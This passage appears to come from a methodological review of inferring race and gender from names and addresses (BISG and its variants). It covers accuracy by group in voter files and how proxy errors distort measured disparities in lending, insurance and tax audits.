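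A weight of 4 compares the area with the country, so it doesn't mean that most residents are Black. Black people make up about 12% of Americans and white people 58%, so this area would be roughly 36% Black and 42% white. BISG would give the same probabilities to a resident whose surname is missing from the census list. For missing surnames, the usual software uses the national racial shares, which cancels the surname term and leaves only the make-up of the area. If the program assigns each person their most likely race, it would label this resident white.

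### When surname and place are related

Replacing P(g | r, s) with P(g | r) assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and place of residence are independent. Families violate this assumption because relatives share surnames and often live near each other. Migration patterns also violate it. Greengard and Gelman note that Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while Asian surnames across the river in Manhattan are much more likely to be Chinese. Imai, Olivella and Rosenman (2022), in *Addressing census data problems in race imputation*, give the example of Santos, which may belong mostly to Hispanic people in one area and mostly to Brazilian Americans in another. The census counts Brazilian Americans as non-Hispanic white.

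To measure the error caused by the assumption alone, Greengard and Gelman calculated every input to BISG from Florida's 2020 voter file and then predicted the race of the same voters. Since the inputs were exact, any error had to come from the assumption. The statewide totals were nearly right, with 1.9% too many Hispanic voters, 2.1% too few Black voters and 0.6% too few Asian and Pacific Islander voters. But BISG underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88% of the counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of all counties. The results for Asian and Pacific Islander voters were similar. Overestimates in the few remaining counties offset these underestimates in the statewide totals.

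Greengard and Gelman didn't investigate the cause, but family ties would produce this pattern. A non-Hispanic person called Martinez often has a Hispanic spouse or parent, and so tends to live where Hispanic families live. BISG assumes that non-Hispanic people called Martinez live in the same places as all other non-Hispanic people, so it overestimates their number in counties with few Hispanic residents.

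Raking is a proposed way to correct BISG estimates using two more facts, the number of voters with each surname in each county and the racial make-up of the state's voters. It repeatedly scales the estimates up or down until they match both. In a test on Florida voters with inputs from the census and a survey, raking reduced the average error from 10% to 4%, and in North Carolina from 7% to 3%.

### First names and gaps in the census

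Many surnames say little about race, but the first name may help. Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which Ioan Voicu introduced in 2018, adds a third factor for the first name f:

P(r | f, s, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(f | r) × P(g | r)

If the person in the example has a first name three times as common among white people as in the other groups, the products become 2.00, 1.35 and 0.05, and the probabilities become 59%, 40% and 1%.

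BIFSG assumes that first name, surname and place are independent among people of the same race. This is often false for Asian Americans, because Korean first names mostly go with Korean surnames and Vietnamese ones with Vietnamese surnames. *ℓBISG* (2026) relaxes the assumption by sorting names into clusters and requiring independence only between clusters.

For years the method also lacked good data. Tzioumis (2018), in *Demographic aspects of first names*, compiled a list of 4,250 first names by race from mortgage applications. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) provided the first census data on first names since 1990. The new tables cover about 53,600 first names and 156,600 surnames, and each set includes the names of roughly nine in ten Americans.

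The people missing from the surname table are disproportionately Hispanic and Asian. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) matched two million voters in Florida and North Carolina to the table and found no entry for 12% of them. The paper reports that this affected 10 to 12% of Hispanic voters, but the counts in its own table imply about 30%, compared with 10% of white voters.

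To fill the gap, they used a language model to turn names into vectors, so that similarly formed names get similar vectors, and trained a neural network to predict race from those vectors. They trained their best version on the full names of voters in four other Southern states. Among North Carolina voters with unlisted surnames, it reduced the average error in a tract's estimated Hispanic share from 12.2 to 3.0 percentage points. In Florida, which has many more Hispanic voters than the states used for training, the error fell only from 8.1 to 5.3 points.

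Errors in census counts can also make BISG rule out a person's actual race or ethnicity. BISG multiplies by the place term, so if the census counted no Hispanic residents in an area, even someone called Gutiérrez there has no chance of being labelled Hispanic. Smaller areas usually give better predictions, and *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) notes that single blocks give the best, but zero counts are also more common in smaller areas. Imai and colleagues found that a fifth of Asian voters in the six Southern states lived on blocks where the 2010 census had recorded no Asian residents. Some had moved in since, the census may have missed others, and the Census Bureau may alter small counts to protect privacy.

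Imai and colleagues' corrected method, fBISG, treats the census count as an imperfect measurement. It adds one person to each group's count, plus the other voters on the block whom the method currently assigns to that group. For example, a voter might live on a block where the census counted 30 white residents and nobody else, and have a surname that is 100 times as common among Hispanic people as in any other group. With five racial categories and no other voters to add, the weights are 1 × 100 for Hispanic, 31 × 1 for white and 1 for each of the other three groups. The correction raises the probability that this voter is Hispanic from zero to 75%.

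### Recall and false discovery rates by group

Elliott and colleagues tested BISG on 1.9 million members of a national health plan and found that its estimates correlated highly with members' self-reported race. A correlation across all members can hide large differences in accuracy between groups, which are easier to see in the voter files.

In *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, Argyle and Barber (2023) used the 2018 voter files of Florida and North Carolina to predict race from surname, census tract and party. They gave each voter the most likely label, and about 15% of the labels were wrong in each state. The false discovery rates in the table follow from their error rates and the size of each group.

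| Group | Florida: share of voters | Recall | False discovery rate | North Carolina: share of voters | Recall | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 65% | 93% | 13% | 71% | 93% | 12% |
| Black | 14% | 67% | 21% | 23% | 66% | 21% |
| Hispanic | 17% | 85% | 18% | 3% | 76% | 40% |
| Asian | 2% | 53% | 43% | 1% | 66% | 48% |

In both states, BISG failed to identify a third of the Black voters. When it misclassified minority voters, it usually labelled them as white, as it did with 25% of all non-white voters in Florida and 32% in North Carolina. It identified fewer than 1% of the voters in the remaining category, "other".

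Base rates explain much of the difference in false discovery rates. Nearly half of the Asian labels in North Carolina were wrong, even though BISG gave that label to only 0.8% of the voters who weren't Asian. Hispanic people also make up a smaller share of voters in North Carolina than in Florida, which helps explain why 40% of the Hispanic labels were wrong in North Carolina, compared with 18% in Florida.

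Imai and colleagues tested their corrections on all six Southern states. The corrected version in the next table combines fBISG with first and middle names and a longer list of surnames. When testing each state, they left its own file out of the name lists to avoid testing on the same voters the lists came from.

| Group | Recall, standard BISG | False discovery rate | Recall, corrected version | False discovery rate |
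|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 91% | 13% | 93% | 8% |
| Black | 73% | 23% | 82% | 15% |
| Hispanic | 81% | 22% | 88% | 20% |
| Asian | 50% | 32% | 70% | 27% |

The corrections improved both measures for every group in the table and reduced the overall error rate from 16.7% to 12.0%. Even with the corrections, the method missed three in ten Asian voters. Results for a single group vary with the details of the calculation. Elsewhere in the paper, standard BISG has a recall of only 64% for Black voters, although its overall error rate is almost the same, at 16.9%.

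#### Women who take a husband's surname

Most married American women take their husband's surname, so when a couple belong to different races, BISG infers the husband's race from the wife's surname. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) reports that this happens often enough to matter for some groups. In the same six states, BIFSG correctly labelled 55% of Asian women and 65% of Asian men, and 79% of Hispanic women and 86% of Hispanic men. Its accuracy was slightly lower for white women than for white men, and slightly higher for Black women than for Black men.

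Dasanaike tested the explanation using North Carolina's old voter files. He selected women who had changed their surname between 2005 and 2026 and lived with a man of another race who shared the new surname. BIFSG correctly identified the race of 11% of the Hispanic women and 14% of the Asian women from their current surname, compared with 51% and 40% from their earlier one. Using the earlier surname did not improve accuracy for women whose partner was of their own race, so the husband's surname, rather than some other trait of women who change their names, caused much of the error.

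Women having the surname of a partner of another race explains only part of the gap between women and men. When Dasanaike left these women out, the gap fell from 9.6 to 4.9 percentage points among Asian voters and from 6.8 to 4.0 among Hispanic voters.

### Good calibration and Black people in mostly white areas

Argyle and Barber found that BISG misclassified about half of the Black voters in census tracts with a median income of $50,000 to $60,000, and nearly all of those in the wealthiest tracts. It misclassified white voters most often in the poorest tracts. Black and white Americans share many surnames, such as Johnson and Brown, so for these names BISG relies mostly on the neighbourhood and tends to mislabel people whose race differs from that of most of their neighbours.

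Yet Imai and colleagues found BISG's probabilities well calibrated for both Black and white voters. The two findings are compatible. For example, 2,000 people might share a surname that is equally common among Black and white people, with half living in a mostly white area and half in a mostly Black one.

| Area | Black people | White people | Probability of being Black | Label | Recall for Black people |
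|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly white | 100 | 900 | 0.10 | White | 0% |
| Mostly Black | 900 | 100 | 0.90 | Black | 100% |
| Both | 1,000 | 1,000 | | | 90% |

The calibration is perfect, since 10% of the people with a probability of 0.10 are Black and 90% of those with 0.90 are. The probabilities also add up to the correct total of 1,000 Black people. But the method mislabels all 100 Black people in the mostly white area, because it has no information that separates them from their 900 white neighbours. Perfect calibration doesn't guarantee perfect recall, which is measured among members of a group rather than among people with the same probability. Using the probabilities instead of labels doesn't identify these 100 people either, because each then counts as one tenth of a Black person. A disparity estimate can therefore be wrong if they earn more than other Black people or get loans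 more easily.

Calibration over a whole state can also hide miscalibration within it, as with the county errors in Florida that nearly cancelled statewide.

Argyle and Barber tried to correct the pattern with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Its inputs were the BISG probabilities, the voter's age, sex, party and campaign donations, and facts about the neighbourhood. They trained it in Florida, giving extra weight to small groups, and applied it to North Carolina, where recall for Black voters rose from 66% to 73%. The share of Black labels that were wrong also rose, from 21% to 23%, because the model labelled more people Black. The improvement was largest in fairly wealthy tracts, though the model still mislabelled many Black voters in the wealthiest ones.

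Dasanaike and Imai suggest that the link between errors and income comes largely from surnames missing from the census list. The link became much weaker when they replaced the national racial shares with predictions based on the name. But that test included only voters with unlisted surnames, who make up about one in eight voters. The surnames Johnson and Brown are on the list, so filling its gaps doesn't change the predictions for Black people with those names. Dasanaike and Imai's full-name model improved the results only modestly for voters with listed surnames.

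### Gender from first names

Gender tools are simpler. They look up a first name and return the share of people with that name who are women. Addresses add almost no information about gender, since women and men mostly live in the same places.

Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, compared the labels from four gender tools and four race tools with how 19,924 scholars described themselves in a survey. The scholars had published in sociology, economics or communication journals between 2015 and 2020. Both kinds of tool made substantially more errors for some demographic groups than for others.

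A tool with only two gender labels misclassifies every non-binary person. It may also be wrong about trans people who keep their birth name, or anyone who chooses an unusual one. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) has three trans authors, who write that popular tools probably can't interpret their names.

National origin affects how accurately a tool infers gender from names. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in the United States, so a tool built on American records will mislabel many Italian men. Chinese names lose information when written in Latin letters, since characters typical of women's names and of men's names can have the same spelling. Accuracy can also differ by race within one country if a tool's data include few people with names common in a minority group.

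In a post about their study, *What's in a Name?*, the researchers recommend using such tools for aggregate measures instead of labelling individuals. Some errors cancel in an aggregate. Suppose a list has 500 women and 500 men, and a tool mislabels 10% of the women and 4% of the men. It mislabels 70 people, or 7%, but counts 470 women, so its estimate of the share of women is only three points too low. Far fewer errors cancel in a subgroup where most of the people the tool mislabels are women, and audits are often done to compare subgroups.

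### From voter files to platform users and other countries

The voter files cover only adult citizens registered in six states of one region. About 9% of the voters Imai and colleagues studied had not reported their race, so the method's error rate for them is unknown. Most other states don't record voters' race. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), a case study of Los Angeles, had to estimate it with BISG and had no individual labels to check the estimates against. The voter files also omit immigrants who aren't citizens. Many people in immigrant communities have rare surnames, so error rates may well be higher among all residents than among voters.

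The racial makeup of a platform's users can differ from that of their neighbourhoods, even if the census describes those neighbourhoods perfectly. In the earlier example with probabilities of 80%, 18% and 2%, suppose that white residents are twice as likely to use the platform as everyone else. Doubling the white weight from 18 to 36 changes the correct probabilities for a user to 68%, 31% and 2%. An auditor can't usually make this correction, because it requires knowing how usage differs by race and the platform doesn't record race. Users may also give a nickname, or a city instead of an address, whereas the voter-file tests used full names and home addresses.

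Scientific authors are another group that differs from the census population. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* applied the census surname list to a large database of articles. The list had no usable entry for the first author of 19% of the articles. Assigning the national racial shares to these authors would have overstated the number of Black and Hispanic authors and understated the number of Asian authors, because Asian people make up a much larger share of authors than of the American population.

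The racial categories also limit these tests. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) uses the usual six categories, including one for everyone of Asian or Pacific Islander origin, and cites the objection that they can't be used to detect disparities affecting particular groups within them. An auditor can't tell from a high recall for "Asian" whether a service treats Vietnamese and Indian Americans differently.

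The inputs and sources of error differ in other countries. Dasanaike tested a related method for inferring religious sect on 3.7 million Lebanese voters. A Lebanese woman keeps her family's surname when she marries, but the state moves her registration to her husband's home locality. Among women registered on another sect's list, the name alone gave the right sect for 52%, but adding the locality reduced this to 29%. Locality is misleading for these women, as surname is for American women who have married someone of another race.

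## How errors in a proxy change a measured disparity

The voter files show how often a proxy for race is wrong. An auditor also needs to know how those errors change a measured disparity, such as the difference between two groups' loan approval rates. The change depends on how many people the proxy misclassifies and on whether their outcomes differ from those of the people it classifies correctly.

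Chen and colleagues analysed two common ways of turning probabilities into a disparity. The threshold estimator gives a person one label if the probability for some group exceeds a cut-off, such as 0.5 or 0.8, and leaves out anyone for whom no probability does. It then compares the average outcomes of the labelled groups. The weighted estimator leaves nobody out and counts each person in every group in proportion to the probabilities:

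weighted mean for group A = Σ pᵢYᵢ / Σ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that person i belongs to group A, and Yᵢ is 1 if the lender approved the loan and 0 if not. A third method, the regression estimator, fits a straight line that predicts Y from p. The slope is the estimated difference in approval rate between people who certainly belong to group A (p = 1) and people who certainly don't (p = 0).

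### Three estimates from the same records

Suppose two districts have 1,000 loan applicants each. Group A makes up 80% of the applicants in the first district and 20% in the second, and the rest belong to group B. The lender treats the groups differently within each district.

| | Applicants in A | Approved | Applicants in B | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 800 | 50% | 200 | 70% |
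| District 2 | 200 | 60% | 800 | 80% |

The lender approves 520 of the 1,000 applicants in group A and 780 of the 1,000 in group B, so the true gap is 26 percentage points. An auditor who knows only where people live sees an approval rate of 54% in District 1 and 76% in District 2. The auditor gives everyone in District 1 a 0.8 probability of belonging to A and everyone in District 2 a 0.2 probability.

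With a cut-off of 0.5, the threshold estimator labels all of District 1 as A and all of District 2 as B, which gives a gap of 76 − 54 = 22 points. The weighted estimator gives group A an approval rate of 0.8 × 54 + 0.2 × 76 = 58.4% and group B a rate of 71.6%, a gap of 13.2 points. The regression estimator divides the 22-point difference between the districts' approval rates by the difference in their probabilities, 0.6, which gives a gap of 36.7 points.

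Now suppose the lender approves 54% of both groups in District 1 and 76% of both in District 2. Group A's overall approval rate is still lower, because most of its members live in District 1, but the true gap is only 13.2 points.

| | Neighbours treated differently | Neighbours treated alike |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 26.0 | 13.2 |
| Weighted estimate | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Threshold estimate | 22.0 | 22.0 |
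| Regression estimate | 36.7 | 36.7 |

The auditor's records are the same in both cases, so the estimates are too. In one case, the weighted estimate is exact and the threshold estimate is too high. In the other, the weighted estimate is half the true gap and the threshold estimate is too low. The auditor cannot tell from the records which case is the real one.

### The error of the weighted estimator

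Chen and colleagues derived a formula for the error of the weighted estimator. Let m be 1 for members of group A and 0 for everyone else. In a large sample, the true approval rate of group A is the average of mY divided by P(A), the group's share of the population. The weighted estimate is the average of pY divided by the same share, provided that the probabilities are calibrated. The error is therefore

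(average of pY − average of mY) / P(A)

Among people with the same proxy value, such as residents of one district, p is the same for everyone, so the average of pY is p times the average outcome. The average of mY is that same product plus the covariance between m and Y, which is positive if members of A have better outcomes than their neighbours and negative if they have worse ones. The products cancel, which leaves

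error = − average of Cov(m, Y | proxy) / P(A)

With two groups, the covariance in a district is p(1 − p) times the difference between A's approval rate and B's. When the lender treats neighbours differently, the covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 × (−0.20) = −0.032 in both districts. Dividing by −0.5 gives an error of +0.064, so the weighted estimate for group A is 52 + 6.4 = 58.4%. The error for group B has the opposite sign, so its estimate is 78 − 6.4 = 71.6%. When the lender treats neighbours alike, the covariance and the error are both zero.

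The weighted estimator therefore misses any disparity among people with the same proxy value. It understates the gap between groups if members of the disadvantaged group do worse than others with the same surname and address, and overstates the gap if they do better, for example because a lender favours them over others with the same income.

The weighted estimator is exact if group membership doesn't help predict the outcome once we know the proxy. Chen and colleagues point out that an automated decision meets this condition when the proxy includes every input to the decision. They simulated loan approvals that depended only on income and predicted applicants' race from income, and the estimator made no systematic error. To do the same for a real credit model, an auditor would have to know how race relates to all of the model's inputs together, which census tables don't show.

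### The error of the threshold estimator

The threshold estimator puts some people into a group by mistake and leaves some members out. Chen and colleagues' formula for the resulting error has three terms, which we can rearrange into two. For group A,

error = false discovery rate × (W − C) − (1 − recall) × (M − C)

C is the average outcome of the group A members the proxy labels correctly, W that of the people it wrongly labels A, and M that of the members it misses. In the example, the false discovery rate is 20% and recall is 80%. When the lender treats neighbours differently, the error for group A is 0.2 × (70 − 50) − 0.2 × (60 − 50) = +2 points, raising its rate from 52% to 54%. When the lender treats neighbours alike, the wrongly labelled people have the same outcomes as the members around them, so the first term is zero and the second lowers the rate by 4.4 points. In each case, group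 B's rate is off by the same amount in the opposite direction.

The first term reflects differences between groups within a place, and the second reflects differences between places within a group. The two terms often have opposite signs, so a small total error may be the result of two larger errors cancelling out.

Chen and colleagues studied about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which lenders had recorded the applicants' race. The public data contain no surnames, so the proxy was the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract. The threshold estimator overstated the gaps in approval rates because it underestimated the rates for Black and Hispanic applicants and got the rate for white applicants about right. The Black applicants it labelled correctly lived in mostly Black tracts, and lenders approved them less often than they approved the Black applicants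 it missed, who lived elsewhere. The weighted estimator understated the gaps because, in the tracts where most people live, lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

The overstatement grew with the cut-off. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%, and those who still had one came from the most segregated tracts. The error was smaller at 0.5 because two opposing errors happened to offset each other more closely, so Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that 0.5 is the better choice. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who are less segregated, the threshold estimator could overstate or understate the disparity, and the weighted estimator was nearly right.

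These results help explain the political dispute over the American government's case against Ally Financial. Critics argued that BISG exaggerated discrimination, and some studies of lending had found overestimates. But the method of turning probabilities into a gap matters as much as BISG itself. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) cites an analysis of small business loans in which the weighted estimator with BISG gave a 1.4-point gap in approval rates, compared with 2.3 points when the researchers estimated race from images.

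### Proxy race in regressions

Regulators and companies often want to know whether a gap remains after accounting for legitimate factors, such as a driver's age in car insurance. They usually run a regression that predicts the price from those factors and each person's race. When race is missing, they use the proxy's most likely label instead. Colorado's draft rules for testing insurers provide for regressions of this kind. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) studies how replacing race with the proxy's label affects the results.

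Without other factors in the regression, the effect it finds for a labelled group is a mixture:

effect for label j = Σₖ (share of people labelled j who belong to group k) × (true effect for group k)

Xin and colleagues tested this on 1.85 million voters in 100 North Carolina ZIP codes. They gave each voter the average car insurance premium for someone of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code, and inferred race from first name, surname and ZIP code. Voters who reported their race as Black had premiums $2.66 a month higher than those who reported it as white.

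Of the 379,681 voters labelled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were white. If each voter had faced the average premium for their race, the average for voters labelled Black would have been $2.08 above the true white average. The average for voters labelled white would have been $0.37 above it, because some of them were Black. The measured gap would therefore have been $1.71, about a third smaller than the true gap. Xin and colleagues conclude that misclassification by itself shrinks gaps. They prove that it can't increase the overall variation between groups if equal numbers of people are misclassified in each direction. The method labelled 140,072 Black voters as white but only 82,036 white voters as Black, though they describe these errors as roughly balanced.

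With the actual premiums, the estimated gap was $3.42, which is 29% too large. Black voters whom the method labelled white tended to live in ZIP codes with a larger share of white residents. White voters whom it labelled Black tended to live in ZIP codes with a larger share of Black residents, where premiums were higher. The errors thus moved people into the group whose premiums were closer to their own, which widened the measured gap.

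The proxy still overstated the gap after controlling for other factors. With age and gender in the regression, the gap was $2.55 by reported race and $3.26 by proxy. Adding the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment reduced these to $1.74 and $2.27, leaving the proxy estimate about 30% too high. For the other groups, the adjusted proxy results were within about 5% of those based on reported race.

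The direction of the error depends partly on how the researchers built the data. The premiums are for a standard driver with a clean record and good credit, so two voters of the same age and gender in one ZIP code have the same premium whatever their race. This closely resembles the example of the lender that treats neighbours alike, in which labels overstate the gap and weighting is exact. If insurers also charged Black drivers more than their white neighbours, for instance because of credit scores, the labels would overstate the gap less and could understate it.

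### The range that a proxy leaves open

Different true gaps can produce the same records, so an auditor can instead calculate every gap consistent with the records. Kallus, Mao and Zhou did this in *Assessing algorithmic fairness with unobserved protected class using data combination* (2022) for an auditor who has one dataset with outcomes and proxies and another with proxies and race, but none with both outcomes and race. According to Xin and colleagues, the paper showed that such data generally don't determine the usual measures of disparity, and worked out the narrowest range of values consistent with the data.

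We can find the range for the two districts by counting. In District 1, the lender approved 540 people, and only 200 residents belong to group B, so at least 340 of those approved must belong to group A, and all 540 could. In District 2, the 760 people approved could include anywhere from none to all of the 200 members of A. Group A's approval rate is therefore between 34% and 74%. Because the lender approved 1,300 people in total, group B's rate is 96% if A's is 34%, and 56% if A's is 74%. The gap could be anything from 62 points in favour of B to 18 points in favour of A.

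A more informative proxy narrows the range. If A made up 95% of the first district and 5% of the second, with the same approval rates of 54% and 76%, the gap would have to be between 12 and 32 points in favour of B.

Assumptions about how the lender behaves can also narrow the range. If the auditor is confident that the lender doesn't favour group A over its neighbours in either district, the gap in the original example can't be smaller than the weighted estimate, so the range becomes 13.2 to 62 points. The regression estimator can sometimes provide a tighter upper limit.

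### Using two wrong estimates as limits

Elzayn, Black and colleagues, in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, give the errors of the weighted and regression estimators in a form that makes them easy to compare. Let m now be 1 for members of the group whose advantage the auditor wants to measure, here group B, and p the probability of belonging to it. Then

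weighted estimate = true gap − average of Cov(Y, m | p) / Var(m)

regression estimate = true gap + average of Cov(Y, p | m) / Var(p)

The first covariance, from Chen and colleagues' formula, is positive if members of B do better than other people with the same probability of belonging to B. The second is positive if, within each group, people with a higher probability do better, for example because they live in a richer district. If both are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the regression estimate is too high. If both are negative, the reverse is true. In either case, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

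When the lender treats neighbours differently, both covariances are positive. The weighted estimate is 26 − 12.8 = 13.2 points and the regression estimate is 26 + 10.7 = 36.7. When the lender treats neighbours alike, the first covariance is zero, so the true gap equals the lower limit. The regression estimate would be exact if approval depended on a person's group and not at all on the district.

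The distance between the limits depends on the quality of the proxy. With calibrated probabilities, the weighted estimate equals the regression estimate multiplied by Var(p)/Var(m), the share of the variation in group membership that the proxy explains. In the example this share is 36%, so the weighted estimate is 36% of 36.7, or 13.2. A perfect proxy would explain all of the variation, so the two estimates would be equal.

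If the covariances have different signs, both estimates err in the same direction, as in an example from Chen and colleagues. An advantaged group makes up 70% of a rich neighbourhood and 30% of a poor one of the same size. The lender approves 70% of the advantaged group and 80% of the disadvantaged group in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% and 30% in the poor one. Overall, the advantaged group's approval rate is 10 points higher, because more of its members live in the rich neighbourhood. The weighted estimate of this gap is 18.4 points and the threshold estimate is 46. The regression estimate is 115 points, which is impossible for a difference between two approval rates.

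An auditor must therefore check the signs of both covariances, which requires knowing some people's race. Elzayn and colleagues propose checking them on a small labelled subset and then calculating the limits from the full data. To allow for chance, they use the outer ends of the two estimates' confidence intervals. In tests on voter records and on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, their limits were up to 5.5 times closer together than those from earlier methods. The formulas also work for other measures of fairness. To compare false positive rates, for example, an auditor would keep only the people whose correct result was negative and let Y record whether the system gave them a positive one.

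The approach grew out of research on American tax audits. The Internal Revenue Service doesn't record taxpayers' race, so academic and government researchers estimated it with BISG for the taxpayer population. They also matched some taxpayers to voter registration records that include race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2025) used this labelled subset and limits of this kind to estimate how audit rates differ by race.

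The match with voter records supplies race labels that the tax agency lacks, but only for some taxpayers. Elzayn and colleagues' method requires the labelled taxpayers to come from the same population as everyone else. Registered voters in states that record race may differ from other taxpayers in income, family situation or the tax credits they claim. The limits would still hold if the covariances had the same signs in both populations, even if their sizes differed. Applying the gap found among voters to all taxpayers would require a stronger assumption.

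### Surnames as a source of missing information

McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, estimate a single figure instead of a range. Their method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), starts from BISG probabilities but replaces the assumption behind the weighted estimator. It allows outcomes to differ between races in the same place, but assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. Economists call a variable used in this way an instrument, meaning that it is related to the unobserved quantity (race), and to the outcome only through that quantity.

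The two districts show how this supplies the missing information. Suppose that District 1 has only two surnames. Of the people with the first, 90% belong to group A, and of those with the second, 60% do. The lender approves 52% of the people with the first surname and 58% of those with the second. If a and b are the approval rates of groups A and B in the district, then

0.9a + 0.1b = 52

0.6a + 0.4b = 58

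The only solution is a = 50 and b = 70, the true rates. Repeating this in District 2 would give 60 and 80, and combining the districts would give the true gap of 26 points. The method needs at least as many surnames as groups, and the surnames must differ in their racial make-up, so it helps that real data contains many surnames.

Solving the equations directly works badly in practice, because few people share both a surname and a neighbourhood, and the solution can include rates below 0% or above 100%. BIRDiE instead fits a statistical model that keeps rates within their limits and can share information between areas. For large datasets, the computation repeats two steps:

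1. It updates each person's race probabilities according to their outcome. If 80% of Black voters and 25% of white voters in an area were registered Democrats, for example, a registered Democrat with a 50% probability of being Black would move up to 76%.
2. It uses the updated probabilities as weights to estimate the outcome rates of each race again.

The steps repeat until the rates stop changing. The BIRDiE estimate is the weighted estimator applied to the final probabilities. These probabilities already take the outcome into account, which removes the covariance that biases the weighted estimator.

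McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on party registration in North Carolina's voter file. The share of registered Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher among Black voters than among white voters. The most popular estimator based on BISG alone estimated the gap at 16.8 points, while BIRDiE estimated it at 48.8. Across their comparisons, BIRDiE reduced the error by up to 84%.

A preprint by McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024), also titled *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, describes the test in more detail and gives somewhat different estimates. In a sample of a million voters, it found a gap of 24.1 points with weighting, 32.5 with each voter's most likely label and 48.5 with BIRDiE. Labels understated this gap, although they overstated the one in the mortgage data. Black and white voters in the same neighbourhood often support different parties, so mislabelled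 voters pull the two groups' averages together.

The assumption about surnames is more reasonable for some outcomes than for others. For party registration, it means that white voters called Smith and white voters called Thomas in the same area are equally likely to be Democrats. For hiring, it fails if a manager rejects applicants because of their names. It can also fail when a racial category combines groups with different histories and incomes. People called Gupta and people called Nguyen both count as Asian, but may differ in ways that affect whether a bank approves their loans.

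McCartan and colleagues tested whether surnames in North Carolina were related to party registration after accounting for race and place. They sorted the surnames into nine groups by likely origin. Some groups still differed in party registration, but most of the correlations were only about 0.01. Adding the groups to the model changed the estimated registration rates by one percentage point on average and by at most 3.6 points. This supports the assumption that surname is unrelated to party registration given race and place, but doesn't establish the same for loans or job applications.

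They then applied BIRDiE to 17 million tax returns for 2019 and estimated that 10.6% of white filers claimed the deduction for home mortgage interest, compared with 6.5% of Black, 4.6% of Hispanic and about 12% of Asian filers. Differences in how many people have a mortgage could account for the lower rate among Black filers, but the rate among Hispanic filers was still 2.5 percentage points lower than the share with mortgages would predict. These estimates depend on the assumption about surnames, and the tax data contain no record of race to check them against.

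### A simpler regression and a better starting point

Fisher and colleagues at the software company Stratyfy offer a method that needs no Bayesian model. One version extends the regression estimator to several groups by predicting approval from each applicant's full set of race probabilities. The other uses maximum likelihood to find the approval rates between 0% and 100% that make the observed decisions most probable. They prove that the estimates from both versions approach the true rates as the sample grows, if the probabilities are calibrated and neither surname nor place affects approval among people of the same race.

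This condition is stricter than BIRDiE's, because BIRDiE can let approval vary by place. This is why the regression estimator estimated a gap of 36.7 points in the two districts when the true gap was 26. In Fisher and colleagues' simulations, their method became less accurate than weighting or thresholding once living in a certain area changed the chance of approval by about 30 percentage points. They suggest predicting race from surnames alone when place affects the outcome, but this discards information and makes the estimates more variable.

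Fisher and colleagues also improved the probabilities. BISG normally starts from the racial mix of the general population, but mortgage applicants are richer than average. In the Los Angeles area, Hispanic people made up 45.1% of the population and 17.4% of mortgage applicants. The researchers therefore calculated a new starting mix from census data on race and income, weighted by the applicants' incomes. This lowered the expected Hispanic share to 26.0%.

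The test used 54,248 applications from 2023, in which the approval rate for Black applicants was 86.9% of the rate for white applicants. The weighted estimator with the general population's mix was typically off by 10.6 percentage points when estimating this ratio, and the regression with the income-based mix was typically off by 2.2 points.

That comparison changes both the estimator and the starting mix, so the regression explains only part of the improvement. The mortgage data contained no surnames, so the researchers drew one at random for each applicant according to the applicant's race, which guaranteed that surnames would satisfy their assumption. The method performed best with the income-based mix, even better than with the applicants' actual racial mix. Correct information should not make an estimate worse, so some errors probably cancelled out.

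According to Xin and colleagues, Kwegyir-Aggrey and co-authors add context to the proxy in another way, using models that learn from labelled data and from information specific to the outcome under study. For the weighted estimator, context helps most when it explains why neighbours of different races have different outcomes. If a lender's decisions depended only on income, adding income to the proxy would reduce the covariance to zero. Context that only predicts race better may leave the covariance as large as before.

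Extra information can even harm a method that uses names as an instrument. First names improve predictions of race, but parents' choices of first name are related to social class. McCartan and colleagues warn that first names may therefore be related to an outcome even among people of the same race, which would violate BIRDiE's assumption.

### Why a more accurate proxy can give a worse estimate

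Suppose that the lender in the two districts approves 50% of group A and 65% of group B in District 1, and 65% and 80% in District 2. The true gap is 24 percentage points. A proxy based on district labels 80% of people correctly, and the threshold estimator happens to be exact, because the people it wrongly adds to each group have the same approval rate as those it leaves out. A better proxy that also identifies the 200 members of B in District 1 labels 90% of people correctly, but the threshold estimate rises to 25 points, because the proxy still labels members of A in District 2 as B and no longer makes the opposite error that offset this.

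In the North Carolina test, which used real data, replacing a voter's county with their census block raised the share of correct labels from 76.2% to 79.6% but barely improved the disparity estimates. Blocks also gave more correct labels than the larger census tracts (78.5%), but the block-based probabilities scored worse on a measure that penalises confident mistakes. McCartan and colleagues advise analysts to prioritise calibration over accuracy. Every estimator in the next table except thresholding needs calibrated probabilities, and each also makes an assumption about how race relates to the outcome.

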